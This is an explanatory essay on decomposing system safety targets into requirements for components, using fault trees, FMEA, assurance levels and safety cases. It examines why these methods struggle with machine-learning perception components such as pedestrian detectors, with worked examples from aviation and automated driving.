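# Decomposing safety targets into requirements for machine-learning components

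## How is a system safety target turned into component requirements?

Engineers usually cannot show that an aircraft, a car or a chemical plant is safe by running it and counting accidents, because serious accidents are too rare. Instead, they set a target for the whole system, which is the highest rate of a harmful event they will accept, and divide it among the parts. Each part gets a requirement strict enough that the system meets its target if every part meets its requirement. Safety engineers call this division allocation, or decomposition.

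In the conventional method, engineers identify the hazards, set a target for each according to its severity, draw a fault tree, allocate a failure budget to each part, check the result from the bottom up, and document the argument in a safety case. The method was developed for parts such as valves, relays and pumps, whose makers know how they fail and roughly how often. Many systems now also contain machine-learning components, which consist of one or more trained models and the processing before and after them. An example is a camera unit that detects pedestrians for a car's brakes. Nearly all proposals for setting safety requirements for these components start from the conventional method and try to repair it.

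Numerical methods of this kind came out of American missile and aerospace programmes in the early 1960s. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for Apollo gave an unacceptably low probability of taking astronauts to the Moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted the methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became a standard text in the field.

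### Hazards and targets

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car not slowing down when it should. Analysts find hazards by asking what would happen if each of the system's functions stopped working or worked incorrectly. At this stage they ignore how the hardware implements the function. They also consider functions in combination, because two failures that are minor separately can be catastrophic together.

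*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's official guidance on how manufacturers can show compliance with its rules, describes the procedure for airliners. It ties the permitted probability of each failure condition (the aviation term for a hazard caused by failures or errors) to the severity of its effect.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
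|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure, one in a billion, also came from an allocation. In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. It estimated roughly that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, which left 10⁻⁷ for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the authority assumed, without counting them, that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. It gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA keeps this number because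 aircraft designed with it and the accompanying qualitative rules have had an acceptable record in service. It also states that the values are not accident-rate goals.

Two of those qualitative rules apply even when a design meets its numerical target. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the event can happen. Because data on component failures are rough, the FAA accepts a result within a factor of three of the target at the two strictest levels.

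### Fault trees and gate arithmetic

Once the hazard and target are set, the analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazard down to the component failures that can cause it. The hazard is called the "top event". The analyst writes its immediate causes below it, then the immediate causes of those, and stops at the level where failure data exist. Stamatelatos and colleagues insist on small steps. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water reaching the tap. An analyst who jumps straight to a burst main in the street will miss the valve between the main and the tap.

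Logic gates join the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the inputs is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. For two inputs with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the arithmetic is:

- OR gate: p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ if the inputs are independent, which for small probabilities is very nearly p₁ + p₂.
- AND gate: p₁ × p₂, if the inputs are independent.

Independence matters far more for the AND gate than for the OR gate. For an OR gate, the sum p₁ + p₂ is a safe upper limit even if the inputs are not independent. For an AND gate, the product p₁p₂ is correct only if one failure does not make the other more likely. In the worst case, the second part always fails when the first does, so the true probability is p₁ and the product can be too small by several orders of magnitude.

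Probabilities also depend on time. If a part fails at a rate of λ per hour and is checked every T hours, the probability that it has failed by the end of the interval is roughly λT. Hidden faults can therefore dominate a fault tree. In one of the FAA's examples, an active part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour over a 2.5-hour flight, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The other part in the pair fails silently at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and is inspected only every 1,000 hours, which gives 4 × 10⁻³. Although the product, 10⁻⁹ for the flight, appears low enough, the FAA marks the design as non-compliant because it also caps the probability of the hidden fault in such pairs at 10⁻³.

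A fault tree can also include events outside the system. The FAA accepts 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour as the probability of a fire in a cargo compartment. If the probabilities were simply multiplied, an extinguishing system that failed one time in 35 would reduce the probability of an uncontrolled fire to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. FAA guidance does not permit that either. Where such a protection has no backup, any single failure that disables it must meet the probability limit for a major failure condition. In both cases the regulator sets a minimum reliability for the parts, so a very low probability for one input to an AND gate cannot be used to justify an unreliable part at another.

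### Allocating a budget: a braking function

Allocation works backwards from the top event to the components. Suppose, for illustration, that a braking function may fail at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Braking fails if the actuator fails or if both redundant sensors fail. The fault tree therefore has an OR gate at the top, whose inputs are the actuator failure and an AND gate over the two sensor failures.

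The engineer gives half the target, 5 × 10⁻⁸, to each side. That is the actuator's requirement. For the sensors, each with probability p of failing in a given hour, and with a self-test at the start of the hour that catches a dead one, independence gives p² = 5 × 10⁻⁸, so

p = √(5 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

Each sensor is allowed to fail about once in 4,500 hours, a requirement thousands of times looser than the actuator's. Redundancy is attractive because two less reliable parts can replace a single part so reliable that nobody knows how to build or test it.

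The split need not be even. If the actuator is expensive to improve, the engineer can give it 8 × 10⁻⁸ and leave the sensors 2 × 10⁻⁸. The sensor branch then loses more than half its budget, but the limit for each sensor tightens only from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, because it is the square root of the branch's budget. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes this step in aviation as a mixture of fault-tree logic and heuristics. In practice, engineers shift budget between parts until every part looks achievable.

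Now suppose that each sensor is as reliable as before, but 1% of sensor failures have a cause that disables both sensors at once, such as a bad batch or a shared power line. The pair then fails from shared causes alone with probability 0.01 × 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. That is about 45 times its budget of 5 × 10⁻⁸, far outside any tolerance for rough data, and it puts the whole braking function at more than twenty times its target.

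The engineer can still meet the target in two ways, both difficult. The first is to demand better sensors, but with 1% of failures shared, each sensor must now reach about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 45 times stricter and removes most of the benefit of redundancy. The second is to keep sensors of nearly the old quality, say 2 × 10⁻⁴, and reduce the sharing. Independent failures then take 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the budget and leave 10⁻⁸ for shared ones, so no more than one sensor failure in 20,000 may have a common cause. Few manufacturers would have a failure record long enough to support such a claim.

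A common-cause failure is the simultaneous loss of several components for one reason, and the "beta factor" is the fraction of a component's failures that identical components share. Stamatelatos and colleagues give an example with three components that each fail with probability 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, all three components fail together with probability 10⁻⁹. A beta factor of 1% raises that probability to 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher, and even a beta factor of 0.1% gives 10⁻⁶. They list ordinary causes such as a flaw in the material, valves left misaligned after maintenance, and check valves that were installed backwards and never tested. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

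### Checking from the bottom up

A fault tree contains only the causes that the analyst thought of while working downwards. Engineers usually check it by working upwards, in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list every component and each way it can fail (its failure modes), then trace the effect of each failure on the system.

Stamatelatos and colleagues also use a pair of redundant amplifiers to show the value of this extra detail. Each amplifier fails with probability 10⁻³. Without knowing how the amplifiers fail, an analyst would have to assume that any failure disables the system, and would add the two probabilities to get 2 × 10⁻³. Experience shows that 90% of failures leave an amplifier "open", so that it gives no signal and the other keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which disable the pair. The remaining 5% are spread across 28 rarer modes, which the analysts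 cautiously count as disabling too. Only a tenth of each amplifier's failures can then disable the system on their own, so the estimated probability of system failure falls to 2 × 10⁻⁴. This tenfold reduction comes entirely from knowing how the amplifiers fail, not from any change to the amplifiers themselves.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) considers failures one at a time, so it misses combinations. Its results cannot simply be combined into a fault tree, because a list of causes drawn up one by one may be incomplete and does not show how the causes relate. The FAA acknowledges that analyzing every part of a modern microcircuit is not feasible. Engineers therefore list failures of functions rather than transistors, and compensate for the lost detail with cautious assumptions, for example that every failure mode leads to the hazard. The FAA also warns that an FMEA typically captures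 only the dominant failure modes, and that an obscure one, such as an intermittent short in the signal being monitored, may defeat a design that otherwise looks safe.

Once the component designs have estimated failure rates, analysts put those rates back into the fault tree and recalculate how likely the top event is. If the result exceeds the target, they change the budgets or the design and repeat the process.

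### The safety case

The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Many engineers draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram breaks a top goal, such as "the train door system is acceptably safe", into smaller goals through explicit strategies, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report. Context and assumptions have their own boxes.

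Gleirscher and Carlan (2017), in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases*, complain that arguments from hazard analysis tend to remain too abstract, with a single box of "evidence" that refers to an entire fault tree. They propose that the argument follow the analysis cause by cause, and try this on a train door controller. One hazard is that the train departs with open doors. The fault tree shows that a faulty optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors is sufficient to cause this, and the argument links that combination to a redesign with more robust sensors and to the tests of that redesign. The FMEA, which works from failures to their effects, identifies the failure mode "door controller calculates wrong door position", which leads to a new requirement that the controller detect inconsistent data. A second hazard, a door that stays shut in an emergency, places conflicting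 demands on the design, so the safety case must cover both hazards.

Gleirscher and Carlan leave out common causes for simplicity. This is a large omission in this example, because dirt or a fault in a shared power supply could blind the encoder and the infrared sensors at once. The argument in the finished diagram would look complete even though it doesn't include that possibility.

### Random and systematic failures

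All the rates so far describe random failures, which happen by chance, such as when a seal wears through or a solder joint cracks. Across thousands of similar parts, the number of these failures per hour is steady enough to predict if engineers count them after early defects have appeared and before the parts near the end of their life. The FAA tells applicants to use the rate from this period.

Systematic failures are built into the design. Software does not wear out, but a program that mishandles a particular sequence of inputs will do so every time and in every copy, so a second copy offers no protection. A failure rate could be defined as how often such inputs occur in use. But to calculate it, an engineer would have to know which inputs cause failures, and an engineer who knew that would normally correct the program. Testing every case is not possible either, because a complex system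 has too many states to enumerate.

Aviation therefore treats the two kinds of failure differently. Pai notes that in conventional aircraft systems only hardware items have received numerical safety objectives. For software, the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid quantitative reliability, and the developer must instead show rigour in finding and correcting mistakes. Assurance levels grade this rigour. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL) from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest, and industrial plant has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4.

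Higher levels require specific additional work. Under DO-178, the aviation software standard, level C tests must execute every statement in the program. Level B tests must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At level A, the developer must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The link between an assurance level and a failure probability is a convention. While EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, was revising its guidance, Airbus objected that assigning an assurance level is not a safety objective. EASA replied that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. No one has shown by measurement that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. Regulators don't expect anyone to do so,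 and accept the level instead.

### Splitting an assurance level

Levels are not probabilities, so engineers cannot multiply them, but the standards allow something similar to an AND gate. If a hazard occurs only when two independent items both fail, each may have a lower level than a single item would need. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement into two redundant requirements: two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one that needs only ordinary quality management. ARP4754, the corresponding guidelines for aircraft, allow two independent items at level B in place of one at level A where the failure would be catastrophic.

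The reasoning is that the system would fail only if a design flaw in one item coincided with a different flaw in the other, so the items must also be developed independently. Two braking channels on separate processors are not independent in this sense if both run the same signal-processing library, or if both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. The criteria in ARP4754 are therefore whether the functions differ and whether the items were developed separately. In ISO 26262, the split also leaves the targets for random hardware failure unchanged, so a manufacturer cannot use it to justify cheaper hardware.

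The credit is based on judgement. No experiment shows that two items at ASIL B are equivalent to one at ASIL D, and the rule doesn't include a beta factor. An engineer who overestimates independence here makes the same mistake as in the sensor calculation, but has no figure like the 45 in that calculation to make the mistake visible.

### What the method needs

The FAA requires applicants to justify their assumptions, including those about failure modes, failure rates and independence. The full method depends on five kinds of knowledge, and all five are in doubt when a component learns its behaviour from training data.

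1. Defined components and interfaces. A budget needs an owner, and a failure needs a known route from one part to the next. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, make the routes explicit with component fault trees, in which each part has its own small tree and passes named failures such as "loss of signal" or "erroneous signal" to its neighbours. If the team behind one component finds that an erroneous input would be dangerous, it can ask the team upstream what might cause one, and that team has to look.

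2. A specification for each component. To say that a part has failed, someone must first have said what it should do and under what conditions. For a cooling system the criterion might be that two of three pumps start and run for twelve hours, and failure is then anything less.

3. A list of failure modes. It can be short even where the design is intricate. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, whose software may be complex but whose possible failures come down to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the prediction.

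4. A stable failure rate, or a substitute that the regulator accepts. Assurance levels are the substitute for software. Pilots get another: the FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error, so it lets applicants assume a correct response where the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

5. Known dependence between failures. Aircraft manufacturers look for it in three separate studies. One goes through the airframe zone by zone for equipment that could damage its neighbours. Another takes outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre and follows each across all the systems it could reach. The third, common mode analysis, examines whether one mistake in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance could defeat parts that the fault tree treats as independent.

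## Which assumptions fail when a component is learned from data?

The upper part of the conventional method changes little when a system contains machine learning. Engineers can identify the hazards of a braking function, grade their severity and set targets without knowing whether someone programmed or trained the pedestrian detector. Problems arise when the fault tree reaches the detector, because the method then depends on the five kinds of knowledge listed above.

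Safety engineers disagree about how seriously machine learning undermines their existing methods. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report a wide consensus that machine learning is "disruptive for safety engineering methods". McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, hold that the existing processes still apply but need additions. Both views are defensible, because the processes work down to the boundary of the learned component but run into difficulty inside it.

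A typical pedestrian detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs a box around each pedestrian. Its developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, then adjust millions of numerical weights until the network's boxes match the marks closely.

### Components and interfaces

A separate detector has a clear boundary. It takes in images and outputs a list of boxes, which other software uses to decide whether to brake. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets a requirement at this boundary. If the car may fail to respond to an intruder in its path with probability at most p_b, and the response depends on perception detecting the intruder, then by the logic of an OR gate, perception may also fail with probability at most p_b.

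An end-to-end model has no such boundary. A single network, trained as a whole, takes in camera images and outputs steering and braking commands or a path for the car to follow. The output must somehow depend on pedestrians, but the network need not produce a list of them, so engineers have no list of detections on which to set a limit for missed pedestrians. They can set a requirement for the whole network, but then they have barely decomposed the safety target.

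Developers can add a second output that lists the pedestrians, but a correct list does not prove that the braking command depends on it. The network could in principle output both a box around a pedestrian and a command to accelerate.

Conventional programs can also have poor internal boundaries, for example when many modules write to the same memory, but their developers can usually restructure them. An end-to-end model lacks internal boundaries by design, because with joint training developers don't have to decide in advance what one part should pass to the next.

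### The specification

Even a detector with a clean interface needs a specification that defines a pedestrian. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call the concept inherently unspecifiable. A definition would have to cover, in terms of pixels, a child on a scooter and a worker half hidden by a van door. Shahbeigi and Hawkins count the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, among the most notable accidents involving deficient safety requirements.

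Developers therefore use examples in place of a definition. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French industrial companies and research institutes, describes this as a basic difference from conventional software, because data rather than instructions determine the component's behaviour. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) lists "data as requirements" among the ways to specify a learned component for a car, along with plain language and formal methods.

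The University of York also publishes the best-known guidance on safety cases for learned components, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021). They acknowledge that the vagueness is part of the appeal, because nobody has to write down what a pedestrian looks like. But they add that it becomes a serious problem for rare events such as accidents, where developers must still show that the system controls the risk.

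A dataset can also introduce requirements that nobody intended. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was meant for both sexes, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. If someone had written "mainly for men" into a specification, reviewers would probably have rejected it at the first review.

The labels are unreliable too. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. In a medical study that Hawkins and colleagues describe, the measured errors of the same model fell by 30% when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. A measured error rate therefore depends partly on the labels, and this matters more when the error budget is stricter.

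Engineers can respond by writing requirements for the data. Hawkins and colleagues ask for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness might require samples from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under street lighting. For accuracy, if the detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, the labellers need a rule for which point of the body counts as the position, such as the extremity closest to the roadway.

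These rules help, but they don't specify how complete a dataset must be. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one framework that offers a standard of comparison. It lists the concepts in a domain, with their variations, and checks how many of them the dataset covers.

Specifications for conventional software can also be incomplete or wrong, but a reviewer can still compare the program with them line by line. Reviewers can't check a neural network this way because no individual weight corresponds to a requirement.

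### Failure modes

Seen from outside, the detector can fail in only a few ways. It can miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there, report one in the wrong place or respond too late. The failures in the FAA's windshear example can be listed in the same way, and a fault tree can use such a list.

An FMEA needs more than this because it starts from the parts, as with the redundant amplifiers. A network's weights don't wear out or short-circuit, and nobody can tell from reading them that the detector will miss people who carry umbrellas.

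Machine-learning theory divides a model's error into parts, but these parts are not suited to decomposing a safety target. Delseny and colleagues describe three. Approximation error arises because the chosen type of model cannot represent the ideal function exactly, generalisation error because the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and optimisation error because the training procedure may stop short of the best available weights. All three are distances between mathematical functions, and the ideal function is unknown. None of them corresponds to a triggering condition, a circumstance such as low sun that exposes a weakness in the model. Engineers have to look for those conditions by testing and by studying the places where the detector will operate.

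The effect of a failure also varies far more than it does for an amplifier. Failing to detect a pedestrian may have no consequence if the person is on the pavement, but may kill them if they are in the car's path. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, reading a 40 mph speed sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70. A standard accuracy score counts each as one error. An FMEA entry that gave a single effect for "misread sign" would be wrong most of the time.

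### Failure rates

Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic. This is true of training, which usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different networks. After training, when the weights are fixed, an ordinary detector is deterministic and produces the same boxes for the same image every time. Its errors are therefore systematic failures, like those of a faulty program.

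A learned component's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the probability of each kind of input in use. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% by night. In a car that meets a tenth of its pedestrians at night, it misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of them. In a car with the same network that meets half of its pedestrians at night, it misses 5.5%, almost three times as many. A manufacturer who measures the rate on one fleet in summer cannot assume it holds for another fleet, or for the same fleet in winter, when nights are longer.

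Conventional software has the same problem, which aviation avoids by using assurance levels instead of failure rates. This approach makes sense if careful developers leave few or no mistakes in the software. But even careful developers of neural networks usually release components they know will make errors.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. The team was unusually open, releasing both the code and a complete safety case for the learned component. One requirement allows the component to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A requirement for a conventional program would not normally allow it to give wrong answers that often.

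The tests that support assurance levels also reveal little about a neural network. The network applies the same sequence of multiplications and additions to every image, so running it on a single photograph of an empty road nearly meets the level C requirement that tests execute every statement, but tests almost nothing about how it handles pedestrians. Without a meaningful assurance level, the engineer again needs a numerical target for the component.

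### Dependence between failures

A detector's errors tend to cluster. If it misses a pedestrian against a dark hedge, it will probably miss the pedestrian again in the next image, because that image is taken a tenth of a second later and is almost the same.

SMIRK processes at least ten images per second, so five images cover about half a second. Suppose that the detector misses a given pedestrian in 7% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss all five in a row with probability 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is roughly once in 600,000 sequences. If the misses always came together, it would miss all five in 7% of sequences, or one in 14. The single-image rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from it where the detector lies between these extremes.

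Errors do not always persist, either. The University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* describes how a network might rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, though the two frames look identical to a person. An engineer also cannot safely assume that errors in successive frames are fully dependent, because a brief error may be harmless to a system that waits for several detections but may make one that acts on single frames brake unnecessarily.

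Borg and colleagues address this by requiring that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the detector miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. This is much stricter than the 7% limit. The requirement allows violations in 1% of sequences, but a detector with a miss rate of exactly 7% would violate it in about 4% of sequences if its misses were independent, and in 7% if they were fully clustered, so that a pedestrian missed in one image was missed in all five. To comply, the detector would need a miss rate of at most about 3.3% with independent misses, or 1% with fully clustered ones.

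A rule for half a second does not cover clusters of failures that last longer or spread wider, such as when a detector performs badly for hours on a wet evening. Every car in a fleet also carries the same weights, so clothing that causes the detector to fail in one car will cause it to fail in all of them under similar conditions. Identical copies of conventional software have the same weakness. A less familiar problem is that separately trained models may also fail on the same images, which limits how much redundancy helps.

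### Retraining

What engineers learn about a detector applies to one set of weights. Developers retrain often, usually to correct a weakness found in testing or use, and a training run can change every weight. The new version may be better at recognising people in low sun but worse at recognising people with umbrellas. Its miss rate, triggering conditions and the way its errors cluster may all differ from the previous version's.

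Updating conventional software and retraining a model can both introduce new faults. In conventional software, an engineer who corrects one function can usually trace which other functions depend on it and focus retesting there. There is no comparable way to show that part of a model's behaviour has stayed the same after retraining. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that frequent retraining breaks the link between the original requirements and the model's current behaviour, and they found few concrete proposals for restoring it.

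### Where existing safety cases begin

Much of the practical guidance starts after the allocation is complete. AMLAS has six stages, from scoping the safety case to deploying the model. Its inputs are system safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, which Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts or regulators to supply.

The running example in AMLAS begins with the requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The next stage turns this into requirements that a developer can test, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels and identifying any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. AMLAS describes two usual ways to check this translation. Experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a system that only just meets the requirements and observe what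 happens.

In the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, the argument pattern for the first stage explicitly assumes (A1.1) that the allocated requirements are correct. They leave the justification to the safety case for the whole system, which is reasonable if that safety case provides it. Engineers who follow SACE, York's companion guidance for whole systems, divide requirements among components and justify each step. But according to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, neither document gives detailed guidance on how to write requirements for a learned component or trace them back to the system.

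SMIRK's safety case, for example, follows the AMLAS patterns and so includes their assumption that the allocation was correct. The system requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop found two ways to violate it. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, although the driver can still brake. It could also brake for no reason, which is less severe, but the driver cannot intervene.

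Some of the requirements have a clear basis. The detector must act when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a threshold that the team took from an earlier system and checked against braking distances at various speeds. The accuracy requirement, 93% within 80 metres, has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance document and did not calculate it from an accepted rate of harm. They tested it empirically, but a test can show only that a detector reaches 93%, not that 93% makes the braking system safe enough.

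SMIRK's false-alarm limit has a similar problem. The detector may report a false pedestrian in at most 0.1% of images, but this limit applies only when the radar has found an object on a collision course. To convert the limit into unnecessary braking per hour, an engineer would need to know how often the radar finds non-pedestrian objects on a collision course, and how false alarms cluster from one image to the next.

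*The Missing Link* (Salay et al., 2021) identifies a general gap in safety arguments for automated cars. Safety cases set requirements for the whole vehicle, while proposals for perception components address the component's performance, and nothing connects the two. For instance, a vehicle-level claim might limit crashes per million miles, while the claim for the detector is that it finds 87% of pedestrians in a test set. Judging whether 87% is enough requires knowing how often the car meets pedestrians in its path, how long the detector can miss one before the car can no longer stop in time, and how often a driver or another sensor would prevent the crash.

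*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) suggests that the conventional method can be applied down to the level of the learned components before problems arise. The study examined the perception system of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, for use on 3.4 kilometres of the A270, a Dutch highway. The researchers analysed the hazards, set safety goals with risk levels, and used fault trees to translate these into goals for each component. From these they wrote 58 safety requirements, separating those for conventional software from those specific to machine learning. They then looked in Apollo's published material for design decisions that would satisfy each requirement.

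Baidu's Apollo met 38 of the 58 requirements. It met all those for conventional software, so the 20 it missed all concerned machine learning, and they made up most of that group. The study assessed only the design, counting a requirement as met if the design provided for it, however well the measure worked. It could also have missed measures that Baidu had not documented publicly. Even so, general carelessness does not easily explain the difference between the two groups.

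### The state of requirement-writing

Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that little work systematically derives safety requirements for learned components from those of the whole system. They see partial specification as the most practical way forward. Engineers who cannot define a pedestrian completely can still write down some properties that any correct detector must respect. It remains an open question how much of a specification is enough. Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness and often reduce it to a single disturbance, such as image noise. Familiar measures are also a poor guide to safety. Recall, the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds, can be high in an unsafe system and low in a safe one. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also recommend "satisfaction arguments", which explain in writing why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one, but few companies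 have adopted any of the tools the two review.

Later that year, a larger York team attempted the whole decomposition for a lane-keeping function. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start with a system target that the probability of the car leaving the safe drivable area be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. They allow perception slightly less than half of this, 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, for errors of more than 0.66 metres in the car's sideways position that last longer than 143 consecutive frames. From this they derive requirements for the network that detects lane markings, including a classification accuracy of at least 0.889.

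The last step is the least convincing. To allow for clustering, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that failures grow more likely by a factor of 1.05 over time, and they require the probability of failure across all 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This gives a maximum error rate of 2.7% per frame, or an accuracy of 0.973. They then relax the required accuracy to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of validation.

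The 2.7% figure is fragile. Multiplying 143 probabilities, one per frame and each 5% larger than the one before, reproduces it exactly, but the values exceed 1 from about the 76th frame onwards. Capping them at 1 raises the allowed error rate to about 24%. The final requirement lies between the two results, so it depended more on engineering judgement than on the target of 10⁻⁸.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also accept that no such calculation covers a fully systematic failure. A network that fails on a particular road surface may fail on every frame until the surface changes, however high its average accuracy. They conclude that developers must eliminate such failures before release, and that if validation finds any reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions are invalid and the team must go back through the safety process.

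## What are the failure modes of a machine-learning component?

Engineers conventionally search for failures with an FMEA, which starts from a list of failure modes. For learned components, however, people use "failure mode" to mean three different things. Suppose a car's stop-sign detector misses a sign during a snowfall. The failure mode may be the wrong output that the rest of the car receives, here a list with a sign missing. It may be the condition that triggered the error, such as snow on the sign. Or it may be the weakness that made the detector vulnerable, such as training data without snow.

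At least one published list, a Microsoft taxonomy of machine-learning failure modes, mixes these meanings. In a mailing-list post, *Failure Modes in ML*, Pai (2019) pointed out that many of its entries described failures of components, while others described flaws in development that could cause those failures.

Each meaning of "failure mode" has a different use. Fault trees use the wrong outputs, because these are what one component passes to the next. Testers need the triggering conditions to know what to photograph or simulate, and developers need to know the weakness to repair it. Engineers can list all the possible wrong outputs from the component's interface, but nobody has found a way to list all the triggering conditions or weaknesses.

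### Wrong outputs

Suppose that the stop-sign detector sends the planning software a list of signs and their positions ten times a second. The list can omit a real sign, include a sign that doesn't exist, give the wrong position for a real sign, or arrive late or not at all. These four failure modes cover every way the output can fail, and they stay the same after retraining. If the list also includes the type of each sign, a wrong type is a fifth failure mode.

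Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, arrive at a longer list by adapting the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed for flows through pipes. Analysts apply guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" to each flow to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. For a camera system, "no" becomes a missed object and "other than" becomes a wrong class, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. "Reverse" might mean that a pedestrian walking towards the car appears to be walking away.

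Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the standard guide words because of experience with real malfunctions. In one of their examples, the Uber crash in Tempe, the software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian in the last seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path properly.

An intermittent detection is a sequence of ordinary hits and misses. A complete list of single outputs covers each hit and miss but doesn't identify which sequences are dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that a car can make up for one missed detection by braking harder afterwards, but may not be able to if the miss persists. Calculating the risk from such sequences requires a further step.

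The argument for completeness also depends on having a correct answer to compare the output with. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that components that predict or plan have no such answer. A good prediction covers the plausible futures, so a component can be wrong to rule out a turn that another driver might make, even if that driver goes straight. For an end-to-end model, engineers can still list the wrong outputs, such as too little braking or steering in the wrong direction, but they learn little about perception from this list.

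### Correct outputs that contribute to accidents

A system can be in danger even when its machine-learning component's output is right, so a list of wrong outputs is incomplete. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) includes these cases. It sorts outputs that could lead to a hazard into four modes, according to whether the output was accurate and whether developers had reason to expect it from training and validation.

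- Expected and accurate: a lane-keeping network locates lane markings correctly, but they are old markings that roadworks have made obsolete. The car follows them into the next lane.
- Expected with error: small errors in the sensors and their placement make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the developers did not allow for their combined effect.
- Unexpected and accurate: an unmanned aircraft has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. It does so when another aircraft appears head-on at short range, although the rules of the air require both to bank right.
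- Unexpected with error: a detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

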